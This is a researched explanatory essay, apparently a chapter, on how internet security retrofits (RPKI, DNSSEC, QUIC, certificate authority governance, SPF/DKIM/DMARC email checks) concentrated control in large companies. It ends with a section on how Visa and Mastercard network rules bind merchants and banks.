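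IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) reports that coverage rose to 70 percent of routes from 54 percent a year earlier. Signing a record is easy for an address holder, and a few large carriers handle so much traffic that their checks protect everybody who connects through them. AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from its peers in 2019, and most other large carriers followed. Ozment and Schechter's model includes only the share of users who adopt, so it leaves out the wider protection that large carriers provide.

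The check covers only the last network on a route, the one that holds the addresses, so an attacker can still announce a false path that ends at the right network. A newer kind of record, called ASPA, lets a network list its providers so that others can spot an implausible path. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted ASPA records from 4,136 networks on 16 November, about 90 more records than a week before. More than 52,000 networks have the older kind, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Validation for Every IP Prefix*. At 90 a week, ASPA would take about ten years to catch up.

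DNSSEC requires work from two groups that each gain little until the other acts. Domain owners have to manage keys and sign their records, and resolvers have to check the signatures. Ozment and Schechter cite a study by Olaf Kolkman, a chair of the IETF's DNS Extensions group, which found that full signing could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needs. Kolkman also said that registries would get no obvious immediate benefit. Bucknall and colleagues report that adoption is still below 10 percent. Checking can be much more common than signing. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99 percent of measured users in Ghana can have signatures checked, but the country's own domain, .gh, is unsigned. HTTPS has also weakened the case for DNSSEC, because a forged DNS answer usually leads to a server without a valid certificate, which triggers a browser warning.

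Source address filtering still depends on goodwill, because it mainly protects other networks. Matthew Luckie and colleagues (2019) analysed tests by volunteers whose computers tried to send packets with false source addresses. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested let such packets out. The researchers notified networks that failed and got 352 blocks of addresses fixed, but about ten times as many remained unfixed. Customers of a network that does not filter have no reason to complain, unlike visitors to a website without HTTPS.

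IPv6 reached about half of internet users by October 2026, according to Bucknall and colleagues, 28 years after the IETF standardised it. Most early adopters had to pay to run both IPv4 and IPv6. The exceptions were large mobile carriers with more customers than IPv4 addresses, such as T-Mobile in the United States and Jio in India. They run IPv6 inside their own networks and translate to IPv4 at the edge. SSH also spread through adoption within single organisations.

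### QUIC: changing the transport without asking the network

Middleboxes had made TCP hard to change. Google avoided this problem with QUIC, a replacement for TCP that it began testing in Chrome in 2013. Google controlled a popular browser and some of the busiest servers, so it could change both ends of a connection itself.

QUIC travels inside UDP, an old, simple protocol that most middleboxes already let through. It also encrypts most of its control information, including the packet numbers and acknowledgements that TCP sends in the open, so middleboxes cannot read those fields and then reject or rewrite them. If a network blocks UDP, the browser falls back to TCP. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that this happened to about 4 percent of the video users who tried QUIC. They also found that the small part of QUIC that was still visible could ossify. When they changed one flag in it, one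 make of firewall began to block QUIC.

Google brought QUIC to the IETF, which set up a working group in 2016. The group replaced Google's own encryption with TLS, separated the transport from the web traffic it carried, and published the standard in May 2021. QUIC was already widespread by then. *Impact of Evolving Protocols and COVID-19 on Internet Traffic Shares* (2022) cites earlier measurements in which Google's QUIC and a similar Facebook protocol together carried 20 to 25 percent of web traffic. Multipath TCP, which has to work with middleboxes, still had a small share. *Measuring HTTP/3* (2021) found that in October 2020, before either the QUIC or the HTTP/3 standard was final, 4.8 percent of websites supported HTTP/3, the version of HTTP that runs over QUIC.

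Network operators objected to QUIC's encryption because it hid the kind of information they had read from TCP's visible fields to measure delay and loss, find faults, manage congestion and detect attacks. An IETF document on the effects of encryption listed these uses in 2018. After a long argument, the QUIC group gave operators one optional bit, which flips once per round trip so that an observer can time the connection. Software must turn it off on at least one in sixteen network paths, chosen at random. The operators had a fair complaint about fault-finding, but some had used the same visibility to slow down particular services or insert advertising into pages. The standard lets whoever writes the software at each end of the connection decide whether to provide the bit, and for most traffic that is a few large companies.

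### Who decides which certificates count

HTTPS took power away from the networks between a site and its visitors, and gave some of it to certificate authorities. Any authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless authority endangers every site. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) found that DigiCert was the most popular authority among the top 500 sites in every country studied except Estonia, Latvia and Moldova. But browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust.

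Symantec owned several of the largest certificate brands, including GeoTrust and Thawte. In 2015 Google found that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission, and it required Symantec to publish all its new certificates in public logs. In January 2017 a researcher, Andrew Ayer, used such logs to find more improper certificates. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only 127 had been improperly issued.

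Google's view prevailed because Google made Chrome. It announced a schedule for rejecting Symantec's certificates, and Mozilla adopted a similar one for Firefox. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert that year for about $950 million and a stake in the company. Chrome rejected the last of the old certificates in October 2018. Symantec's three brands had accounted for 20 percent of the certificates on top sites in the scan by Mirian and colleagues, and every site using one had to replace it.

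The evidence against Symantec was good, and the public logs let outsiders check it. Browser makers can also use this power to set ordinary policy. In 2019 certificate authorities voted down Google's proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. Apple then announced that Safari would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020, and the authorities had to comply. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors.

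The retrofits therefore changed the original decision to trust every machine, but mostly by moving that trust to other organizations. A web user no longer has to trust the café's Wi-Fi or the internet provider with the contents of a page, but now relies on a browser maker's list of trusted certificate authorities, and often on a company such as Cloudflare, which decrypts traffic to deliver its customers' pages. RPKI moved trust to the five regional address registries. If a registry replaced a network's record with one naming somebody else, every carrier that checks these records could reject the network's routes.

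Governments have begun to challenge the browser makers' position. In 2024 the European Union passed a law that requires browsers to recognise website certificates from providers that its member states approve. Hundreds of security researchers had warned that a government could use such a provider to intercept its citizens' traffic. The final text lets browser makers take precautions when they have well-founded security concerns.

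## Email: how missing sender checks gave large mailbox providers control

A packet with a false source address can still arrive, and so can an email with a false sender. Postel (1982), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, set out how one mail server passes a message to another, and servers still follow much the same steps:

1. The sending server connects and gives its name.
2. It sends a MAIL command with an address, the envelope sender, to which the receiving server can return error reports.
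3. It gives the addresses of the recipients.
4. It sends the message, which begins with header lines such as Subject and From.

The recipient sees the From line but normally not the envelope sender. The protocol doesn't require either address to be genuine, or the two to match. Honest senders often need them to differ. A shop that hires a firm to send its newsletter, for example, may want the firm to deal with the error reports. But a fraudster can put their own address in step 2 and write service@bank.example on the From line in step 4.

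Anyone could send mail to anyone without permission, so the receiving side had to decide what to keep. This took little work in 1982. By the mid-2000s most email was spam, and the companies with the most mailboxes had the best information about who was sending it.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

Engineers have since added three checks, all of which use records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS. Suppose Ana writes from ana@blue.example.

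SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, checks the machine that sends the message.

1. The owner of blue.example publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail.
2. The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope sender and looks up the list.
3. The message passes if the machine that connected is on it.

SPF does not check the From line. A fraudster can therefore pass by publishing a list of permitted mail servers for scam.example, using that domain in the envelope and naming a bank on the From line.

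DKIM, DomainKeys Identified Mail, checks that nobody has altered the message.

1. Ana's mail server computes a digest of the text and of certain header lines. It signs the digest with a private key and attaches the signature, which names blue.example as the signer.
2. The receiving server fetches the public key of blue.example from the DNS.
3. It computes the digest again and checks it against the signature. If someone has added a sentence, the check fails.

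The signing domain doesn't have to match the domain on the From line, so scam.example can put a valid signature on a message that claims to come from a bank.

DMARC ties the other two checks to the From line. Its current specification is *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026).

1. The receiving server takes the domain from the From line and looks for a DMARC record.
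2. It runs the SPF and DKIM checks.
3. It looks for a pass that belongs to the same domain as the From line. By default a subdomain such as mail.blue.example counts as a match.
4. If there is no such pass, the message fails. The server then considers what the domain's owner has asked for, which can be "none" (no special treatment), "quarantine" (usually the spam folder) or "reject".
5. It sends the owner regular reports on mail that used the domain.

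Step 4 addresses the problem Ozment and Schechter described, that Bob cannot tell whether an unsigned message from Alice is a forgery. If Alice's domain asks receivers to reject messages that fail the checks, Bob's provider no longer has to guess.

### One message through a mailing list

A mailing list is a program that sends each message it receives to all its subscribers. Suppose that Ana posts to a gardening list at lists.example from her blue.example address, and that blue.example asks receivers to reject messages that fail its sender checks. Ben subscribes to the list from an account at a large provider. As most lists have always done, the list puts its own address in the envelope, so that it receives notices about dead accounts, and adds a footer that explains how to unsubscribe.

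| | Ana writes to Ben directly | Ana writes to Ben through the list |
|---|---|---|
| From line | ana@blue.example | ana@blue.example |
| Envelope sender | ana@blue.example | garden-bounces@lists.example |
| SPF | Passes for blue.example | Passes for lists.example |
| Text | As Ana's server signed it | With a footer added |
| DKIM signature of blue.example | Valid | Broken |
| Pass that matches the From line | Two | None |
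| DMARC | Passes | Fails, with a request to reject |

Ben's provider refuses the message, although Ana wrote it and Ben asked for it. The list software then receives an error report about his address and treats it as a sign that his account is dead. Mailman, a widely used list program, by default suspended a subscriber after recording such errors on five days. If Ana posts every day, Ben and everyone else at a strict provider can lose their subscriptions within a week, while she notices little.

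The designers of DMARC had companies such as banks in mind. A bank owns its domain and writes all the mail that uses it, so it can reasonably ask others to refuse mail that anyone else sends under that domain. A mailbox provider also owns its domain, but its customers write the mail. By publishing a "reject" policy, the provider decides for its customers that they may not send mail from their addresses through anyone else's server.

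### Why the IETF did not write the rules first

In 2004, ten years before DMARC caused this trouble, the IETF set up a working group called MARID to agree on a sender check, using a DNS record to identify authorised mail servers. The leading proposal, Sender ID, combined SPF with a Microsoft method that used a message's headers to identify who was responsible for it.

In an updated patent statement (Sandbo, 2004), Microsoft listed applications in the United States, Europe, Japan, China, Korea and India that anyone who implemented Sender ID would probably infringe. Microsoft told the IETF it would license them free of charge, but each implementer had to sign an agreement with the company. Open-source projects could not accept this because their licences let anyone who receives the software pass it on without signing anything (Cover Pages, 2004).

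The Apache Software Foundation, whose SpamAssassin was a popular spam filter, said in an open letter that it would not deploy Sender ID (*Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID*, 2004). The chairs of the IETF working group then found no consensus on deploying Sender ID and blamed the patent claims (InternetNews' *MARID Floats Sender ID Compromise*). They suggested separating Microsoft's method from the rest. AOL, until then the largest backer of Sender ID after Microsoft, withdrew its support to continue with SPF (InternetNews' *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group*). The IETF closed the group on 22 September 2004.

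Patents were only one cause. Hardie (2004), the IETF's area director, thought that more time would not produce agreement and that engineers should gather deployment experience instead. He pointed to basic disagreements from the start over what the DNS record should contain and how servers should check it. *Internet Task Force Shuts Down Anti-Spam Working Group* (Seltzer, 2004) likewise called the patent dispute only the latest crisis. Still, the licence mattered for control as well as convenience. If the group had accepted it, anyone who wanted to run the standard check on incoming mail would have needed an agreement with one company that also ran Hotmail.

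In 2006 the IETF published both SPF and Sender ID as experiments, and Microsoft promised that year not to enforce its patents. By then SPF was much more widely used. In 2012 the IETF ended the experiment after a review found hardly any domains set up to request the Sender ID check. DKIM, which merged proposals from Yahoo and Cisco, became an IETF standard in 2007.

The checks were still not linked to the From line, and large companies supplied that link privately. PayPal, a frequent target of forgers, arranged with Yahoo in 2007 and Google in 2008 that they would discard mail in its name that failed the checks. In January 2012 a group that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, AOL, Facebook, PayPal and Bank of America published the arrangement as DMARC, for anyone to use. A year later the group reported that DMARC covered about 60 percent of the world's consumer mailboxes. A group of 15 companies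 could achieve this only because a few providers hosted so many of the mailboxes.

The DMARC specification became an RFC in March 2015, but only as an informational document (EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis*). It went through a channel for independent authors, without the IETF's endorsement, according to The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained*. The engineers who would normally have asked how the design affected mailing lists had no vote on it.

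### Yahoo and AOL change one word

On the first weekend of April 2014, Yahoo changed the DMARC record of yahoo.com to "reject" in response to a wave of phishing messages that forged its customers' addresses (Virus Bulletin, *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, 2014). AOL did the same later that month, after spammers obtained its customers' address books and sent forged mail to their contacts.

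John Levine, an email specialist who later co-edited the revised standard, wrote in CircleID's *Yahoo Addresses a Security Problem by Breaking Every Mailing List* (2014) that most legitimate list mail fails DMARC through no fault of the lists. Administrators discussed the problem on a mailing list for North American network operators, in a thread titled *Yahoo DMARC breakage*. Simes (2014) saw the errors on a variety of lists he ran and put their Yahoo subscribers under moderation.

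Yahoo knew roughly how much disruption its policy caused. Its statement, which appears in a reply by Laszlo (2014), estimated that the policy affected about 30,000 sending services and called the necessary change "not terribly difficult to implement". Laszlo saw nothing to complain about because, in his view, a mail system may refuse any mail it likes. Another operator in the exchange compared the policy to an attack on his service. Laszlo's principle covers mail sent to Yahoo's own mailboxes, but it applies less well here because Yahoo had asked other providers to refuse mail that their customers wanted, and they had complied.

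People had warned of this beforehand, but not where most domain owners would look. Keating (2014) pointed out in the same thread that a 2011 IETF document about an earlier scheme advised keeping strictly controlled mail separate from personal mail that passes through lists. Earlier in the thread, Sullivan (2014) had noted that DMARC's own website recommended DMARC to "everyone" and had no prominent warning about domains with many ordinary users.

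Most list operators chose to change the From line rather than leave messages untouched, without footers or subject-line tags. Spam Resource's *DMARC and Mailing Lists* (2015) recommended header changes that roughly matched those Google and Yahoo had made for their own discussion groups. Ana's post now arrives from garden@lists.example, perhaps with "Ana via Gardening" as the display name. This passes DMARC because the list owns the domain on the From line. It also misdirects private replies and gets readers used to accepting a familiar name beside an unfamiliar address, a combination that forgers use. The IETF's own lists rewrite addresses this way.

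The work of adapting therefore fell to the mailing lists, while Yahoo only edited one word in a DNS record. It is hard to see how list operators could have refused, since any who held out would have lost subscribers at every provider that honoured the record.

### Twelve years of repairs

Engineers tried to restore the old behaviour with the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF published as an experiment in July 2019 (*RFC 8617 on The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*). With ARC, the list checks Ana's message on arrival, records that her signature was valid, adds its footer and signs the record. Ben's provider can then verify that the record came from lists.example.

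A receiver cannot verify that the claim in an ARC record is true. A spammer's server could sign a record falsely claiming that a message from a bank was valid on arrival. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) attributes ARC's failure to this gap. ARC works only if each receiver knows which forwarders to trust, and in ten years nobody built a system for that. Providers that checked ARC records mostly kept short lists of forwarders they trusted. The records also did not show what a forwarder had changed, so a receiver could not tell an added footer from an added paragraph asking for money.

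The IETF's DMARC group now has a single task, to retire ARC, which its charter describes as having had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact" (*Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*). Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026) reports that on 14 November 2026 the chair proposed dropping the retirement document until a successor is ready, and invited comments until the end of the month. ARC officially remains an experiment. CaptainDNS's *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026) reports that Gmail and Apple's iCloud still use it.

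DMARC became an IETF standards-track document on 20 May 2026, in three parts (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026)). The IETF (2026) announced the main part as RFC 9989, which replaces the 2015 text. Two of its rules matter most for who decides what happens to a message. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a "reject" policy. Receivers must not refuse a message only because its domain asks them to, and if they know nothing else about the message, they must quarantine it instead.

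The first rule is weaker than some participants wanted. Matt (2023) proposed that domains open to the general public "MUST NOT" use "reject", which in IETF usage is a prohibition. The final text has "SHOULD NOT", which allows exceptions for good reasons. Neither wording would bind Yahoo, since the IETF cannot penalise anybody. The final text says that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail, that its advice is unlikely to change their behaviour, and that list operators treat rewritten From lines as "a fact of life". In 2026 control of the specification passed from the companies that wrote it to a public standards body, but the practices those companies had established did not change.

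The more ambitious repair is a new version of DKIM. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, propose that each server which alters a message should attach instructions for undoing the change. In Ana's case:

1. Ana's server signs the message as before, and also signs whom it is for.
2. The list adds its footer, attaches an instruction that amounts to "remove the last two lines", and adds its own signature.
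3. Ben's provider checks the list's signature, removes the two lines and checks Ana's signature on what is left.

The provider then knows exactly what Ana wrote and what the list added. Naming the recipient also helps against replay, in which a spammer obtains one validly signed message and sends copies to millions of people. The IETF gave its DKIM group a new charter for this work in February 2025, according to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2*. The ninth revision of the draft is dated 1 November 2026. The three engineers work for Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, a small independent mail company. Receivers would keep their discretion under DKIM2, since its designers expect providers to score the reputation of whoever changed a message.

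### The rules for bulk senders

For its first decade DMARC was voluntary for senders. On 3 October 2023 Google and Yahoo both announced that they would require it from anyone who sent them mail in bulk, and in April 2025 Microsoft followed. Their own sender guidelines set these terms:

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages or more a day to personal Gmail accounts | "Significant volume", with no figure | More than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer addresses, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail |
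| Checks | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.3 percent | Below 0.3 percent | No published limit |
| Marketing mail | One-click unsubscribing | One-click unsubscribing | A working unsubscribe link, as a recommendation |

All three accept a DMARC record with the request "none", so the rules don't force anyone to repeat what Yahoo did in 2014. But they do require the From line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, so a charity that uses a mailing company to send its newsletter to thousands of people can no longer send it from a Gmail address and needs its own domain.

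The companies tightened enforcement in stages. In February 2024 Google began delaying a small share of mail that broke its rules, and in April it began rejecting some of it. Senders had until June to add one-click unsubscribing. In November 2025 Google announced wider rejections. Microsoft first planned to send noncompliant mail to the junk folder, but before the start date it decided to reject that mail instead.

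Google permanently counts a domain as a bulk sender once it reaches the threshold a single time. Google also says it will not help bulk senders with delivery problems while their complaint rate is above 0.3 percent, and they must stay below that rate for seven consecutive days before asking again. At 5,000 messages a day, 15 complaints are enough to reach the limit.

Google asks all senders to keep complaints below 0.3 percent and to use either SPF or DKIM. The complaint limit is harsh on small senders. A club that writes to 300 Gmail users reaches 0.33 percent if one member clicks "report spam" by mistake. The club probably won't find out, because Google's Postmaster Tools, which shows senders their complaint rate, displays data only for domains with a sizeable daily volume.

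In Ozment and Schechter's terms, these rules are a mandate, like the card companies' requirement that online shops use HTTPS. No standards body or legislature adopted them, and the IETF had not endorsed DMARC when Google and Yahoo made it compulsory. Three companies could impose the rules because most businesses need to reach their customers at Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook.com.

### Has forged mail declined?

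Forgery of exact domains has fallen sharply where their owners use "reject" and large providers honour it. Twitter's postmaster reported in 2014 that forged messages in the company's name had dropped from about 110 million a day to about 1,000. HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, said in 2016 that DMARC had stopped 300 million phishing messages in its name that year. Yahoo said its 2014 policy nearly stopped the forgers overnight, but gave no figures.

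After the bulk rules took effect, Google reported that its users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. This is good evidence that senders complied but weaker evidence that fraud fell, because unauthenticated messages include both forgeries and legitimate mail from badly configured servers, and a drop in either lowers the figure. Only Google has the records that would show how much each fell.

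An independent test suggested that sender checks did not reliably keep forged email out of inboxes. Hang Hu and Gang Wang sent forged messages to accounts they had opened at 35 popular mail providers for *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018). Most providers ran the checks, but nearly all still let some forgeries into the inbox, and few warned the reader. In the same study, a warning lowered the share of people who clicked a link in a forged message from 48.9 to 37.2 percent. The test predates the rules for bulk senders, so providers may do better now.

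Phishing as a whole has not declined. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted almost five million attacks in 2023, a record at the time. DMARC has made it much harder to forge an exact domain, but criminals have largely moved to other methods. They can register a domain that looks like a bank's, put the bank's name in the display name beside an unrelated address, or break into a real account. Herr and Levine state that DMARC covers only forgery of the exact domain, so it does not stop these methods.

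### Who hosts the mail

Gmail has well over a billion users, but a count of personal accounts leaves out companies, schools and governments that use their own domain and pay someone else to run the mail. Enze Liu and colleagues studied who runs the mail for such domains in *Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021). Each domain that receives mail publishes an MX record in the DNS, which names its mail server. Counting the names alone gives wrong answers, because a customer can give Google's server a name under its own domain. The researchers therefore also connected to each server and examined its certificate and greeting.

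In June 2021, Google handled mail for about 29 percent of the roughly 93,000 domains that had stayed on a list of the most popular websites, and Microsoft for about 11 percent. About 8 percent ran their own mail servers, down from about 12 percent four years earlier. Yandex had a large share in Russia and Tencent in China, while Google and Microsoft usually led elsewhere.

These shares probably understate the concentration. Some organisations route incoming mail through a security firm such as Proofpoint before it reaches Microsoft, and the method identifies only the first company to receive it. The study also gives every domain equal weight, so gmail.com counts the same as a small club's domain. On the other hand, a share of 40 percent still leaves many other hosts operating, and concentration is lower among organisations than among personal accounts.

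Shared hosting also weakens the checks. Thousands of companies that use Microsoft's mail service list Microsoft's servers in their SPF records. In *Forward Pass* (2023), Liu and colleagues used the forwarding features of large providers to send forged mail that passed the checks for other organisations' domains, including state.gov. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2023), by Stefan Czybik and colleagues, examined the SPF records of 12 million domains. About a third of the domains with a record authorised more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail, so those records prove little about who sent a message.

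### Passing the checks and reaching the inbox

A DMARC pass shows that a domain's owner authorised the use of its name. Herr and Levine stress that it does not show whether the message is safe or wanted, and that receivers may refuse mail that passes. In 2004 the security firm CipherTrust found that more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF, because spammers had been quick to publish records for their own domains.

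Delivery depends on reputation, which each provider works out for itself from complaints, past volume, message content and the history of the sending IP address and its neighbours. Authentication makes reputation more accurate, since a provider that knows which domain sent a message can judge it by that domain's history. But a new domain has no history, even if its authentication records are perfect, and providers tend to treat unknown senders with suspicion.

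Small operators complain most about this. Carlos Fenollosa, a Spanish engineer, wrote in 2022 that he had given up running his own mail server after 23 years. He had set up the checks correctly, but large providers kept discarding his mail or putting it in the spam folder, partly because of other machines on nearby addresses. T-Online, Deutsche Telekom's email service and one of Germany's largest, refuses mail from unknown servers until their operators ask in writing to be admitted, and it expects them to publish contact details. Many cloud hosts block outgoing mail connections altogether.

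This evidence comes mainly from people who had trouble, and people whose servers work have less reason to write about it. Hu and Wang's experiment offers some support, since the same forged messages reached the inbox more often from a fixed address than from a changeable one, the kind home connections use. But it tested forgeries, and providers have good reason to distrust home connections because infected computers often use them to send spam.

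Spam filters also treat the same mail differently. Hassan Iqbal and colleagues (2022) opened 102 accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for messages from candidates in the 2020 US elections. Gmail marked about 68 percent of the Republican messages as spam and about 8 percent of the Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of the Democratic messages as spam, but by smaller margins. The researchers did not claim that anyone intended this, and the gap at Gmail shrank when they moved messages out of the spam folder. The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022. A federal judge dismissed the case, in part because American law protects companies that block material they consider objectionable.

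The providers have a strong case for some filtering. Google says it blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, and few people would want an inbox without that. Anyone can implement SPF, DKIM and DMARC without a licence because they are open specifications, unlike Sender ID in 2004. The bulk rules mostly burden marketing companies, and the complaint limit depends on recipients' judgements. If providers explained each refusal in detail, spammers would use the explanations to adjust their messages. The IETF accepts this concern and notes in its DMARC text that revealing the reason for a rejection can help an attacker.

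Independent mail operators mostly accept the need for filters but object to how the large providers run them. A provider can accept a message, report success to the sending server and then delete it, which the IETF text describes as "silent discard". The sender isn't told and has no one to appeal to. Fenollosa wanted penalties to expire and providers to stop blocking whole ranges of addresses for one machine's offence. Neither change would reveal much to spammers. Google and Microsoft also sell mail hosting, so every small operator who gives up is a possible customer. There is no good evidence that they filter to win these customers, but they have little commercial reason to fix the problem.

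Independent operators have the better argument on procedure, because the need to stop spam justifies hidden scores but not the lack of any way to correct them. Google's seven-day rule for bulk senders shows that a provider can publish a way for senders to recover. Many small operators now receive mail on their own servers but pay a larger company, such as Amazon, to send their outgoing mail from addresses with an established reputation. This gets their mail delivered, but the larger company can also refuse to carry it.

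## Payment cards: how network rules bind merchants and banks

Payment cards have had a central rulebook since the 1970s. Banks agree to follow it by signing a contract with a network such as Visa or Mastercard, and shops agree by signing one with a bank. Shops pay the fees but have never had a vote on the rules.

### Where the money goes in a $100 purchase

Suppose Maya buys something for $100 in a shop with a Visa credit card. Besides Visa, the payment involves Maya, the bank that issued her card, the shop, and the shop's bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) describes the steps in such a payment.

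1. The shop's terminal reads the card and passes the details to a processor, a company that handles card data for shops, which forwards them to the shop's bank.
2. The shop's bank sends a request for approval through Visa's network to Maya's bank. The first six to eight digits of the card number identify that bank.
3. Maya's bank checks her account, looks for signs of fraud and approves the purchase. Maya leaves with her goods.
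4. Over the next one to three business days, Maya's bank pays the shop's bank $100 minus the interchange fee, the part of a card payment that the merchant's bank pays to the cardholder's bank.
5. The shop receives $100 minus a larger fee, which covers everyone's share. Maya owes her bank the full $100.

| Part of the fee | Who receives it | Who sets it | Amount on $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | Maya's bank | Visa | $1.75 |
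| Network fee | Visa | Visa | About $0.14 |
| Processing | The processor and the shop's bank | The processor, in competition with others | About $0.81 |
| Total | | | $2.70 |

The interchange figure is the rate that Visa (2025) set for a standard rewards card in an ordinary shop from October 2025. The total is what Square, a processor, charged in 2024. Merchants can shop around for a processor, but they have little or no chance to negotiate the other two parts.

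Interchange also depends on which card the customer uses. In the same shop it is $1.61 on Visa's basic credit card and up to $2.40 on its most expensive one, Visa Infinite. On a debit card from a large bank it is about 26 cents, because federal rules cap it. A retailer can get Visa's lowest rate on ordinary credit cards if it has at least 128.3 million transactions worth $8.45 billion a year, but even a retailer of that size pays the full rate on premium cards.

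American merchants paid $198.25 billion in card fees in 2025, or 1.59 percent of all card purchases, according to the Nilson Report's *Merchant Processing Fees & Industry Economics*. For 2024, the consultancy CMSPI estimated the fees at $236 billion, compared with Nilson's $187.2 billion (Chain Drug Review's *Credit and debit card swipe fees tallied $236 billion in 2024* (2025)).

### Why the banks stopped bargaining over the fee

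Bank of America launched BankAmericard in California in 1958. It issued the cards and signed up the shops itself, so it did not share the fee with another bank. In 1966 it began to license the card to other banks, which let one bank's cardholders buy from shops that used another bank.

Stearns (2007), in *Think of it as Money*, a history of Visa, explains why Bank of America's licences failed. The shop's bank was supposed to pass on to the issuing bank what it had charged the shop, or its average charge to all its shops, minus a processing fee, but nobody could check the figure. The shop's bank might also charge almost nothing in return for a large deposit, which left the issuing bank with almost nothing even though the issuing bank bore the risk that the cardholder wouldn't pay. Bank of America could not fine a licensee that cheated, and to change a rule it had to negotiate a new contract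 with each licensee.

In October 1968 a meeting of the licensees in Columbus, Ohio, broke down in argument. Dee Hock, who managed the card centre of a Seattle bank, persuaded the others to study the system's problems together, and they found losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1970 about 200 licensed banks replaced the licences with a company they owned jointly, National BankAmericard Inc., which took the name Visa in 1976. Interbank, a rival cooperative formed in 1966, became Mastercard.

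Hock designed the board so that no single bank could dominate it. Votes depended on card volume, but regions and small banks had their own seats. The most important change was in the membership contract, in which each bank agreed to follow the rules "as they now exist or are hereafter modified". This fixed the main weakness of the old licences, but it also committed banks to rules that nobody had written yet. Hock says he wanted merchants to be members as well. The banks refused because merchants with votes might have cut the fees that shops paid.

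The new company set a common interchange fee in 1971. Its financial specialist, Ron Schmidt, was still collecting data on costs when Hock asked him for a rate. His unfinished model produced a rate of about 2.6 percent. Hock thought this too high, since banks were then passing on about 2 percent, and proposed 1.95. Schmidt believes Hock avoided a round 2 percent because 1.95 would look like the result of a calculation.

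A common fee spared banks from negotiating in pairs, which for two hundred banks would have meant 19,900 separate agreements. It also protected the shops' banks in bargaining. Because shops had to accept every member's cards, a bank that issued cards could otherwise have demanded a high fee, and the shop's bank could not have refused. Brookings (2006) predicted that if everyone bargained separately, large merchants would get lower fees and small ones might pay more.

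The main early legal challenge came from NaBanco, a company that processed card payments for shops but issued no cards. NaBanco paid interchange on every purchase, while a bank that served the shop and had also issued the customer's card paid none, so such banks could offer shops a lower price. NaBanco sued, arguing that the interchange fee was price-fixing by competing banks.

NaBanco lost at trial in 1984 and on appeal in the Eleventh Circuit's *National Bancard Corporation v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (1986). The appeal court accepted that no bank could alone offer a card that works everywhere, and that such a card needs a common rule for dividing the money. It defined the market to include cash and cheques, and accepted that Visa's share was 5 percent or less. It also noted that two banks could still agree on a different fee if they bypassed Visa's clearing system.

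The court also thought the fee would stay fair because the banks on Visa's board both paid and received it. This is the weakest part of the ruling. Only members that issued cards could vote, and they made up about 14 percent of the membership in 1983. Even a bank that both paid and received the fee was hardly neutral, because it could charge its shops for the fees it paid and keep the fees it received.

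Mastercard sold shares to the public in 2006 and Visa in 2008. Both companies now answer to shareholders rather than to member banks, but issuing banks still receive the interchange fee and merchants still have no vote.

### What the rules stopped merchants and banks from doing

*Boyd Gaming Corporation et al v. Visa Inc. et al* (2020) lists the rules that a group of merchants objected to when they sued the networks. Three kinds of rule did the most to lock in the fees.

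Under the honour-all-cards rule, a shop that accepts any Visa credit card must accept all of them, whichever bank issued them and whatever they cost the shop. The rule had a good purpose, since travellers need to be able to rely on the logo in the window. But it prevents a shop from refusing premium cards, or from accepting one bank's cards only at a lower fee. The networks have extended the principle to phones, so a shop must also accept any digital wallet that holds one of the network's cards (Digital Transactions' *What Price Honor?*). A proposed settlement, which a US judge provisionally approved in June 2026, would let shops refuse some categories of card (American Banker's *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants*).

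The anti-steering rules prevented shops from adding a surcharge for expensive cards, offering a discount for cheap ones, or otherwise favouring one kind of card. Suppose half of a shop's customers pay with a credit card that costs the shop $2.20 in interchange on $100, and half with a debit card that costs it 26 cents. If the shop must charge everyone the same price and passes on the whole cost, each customer pays $1.23 extra. Debit users then pay 97 cents more than their cards cost the shop, and credit card users pay 97 cents less. If the shop could instead charge everyone 26 cents extra and add a $1.94 surcharge for credit cards, each group would pay for its own cards, and some credit card users would probably switch to debit. The rules prevented this, so cardholders had little reason to care what their cards cost the shop.

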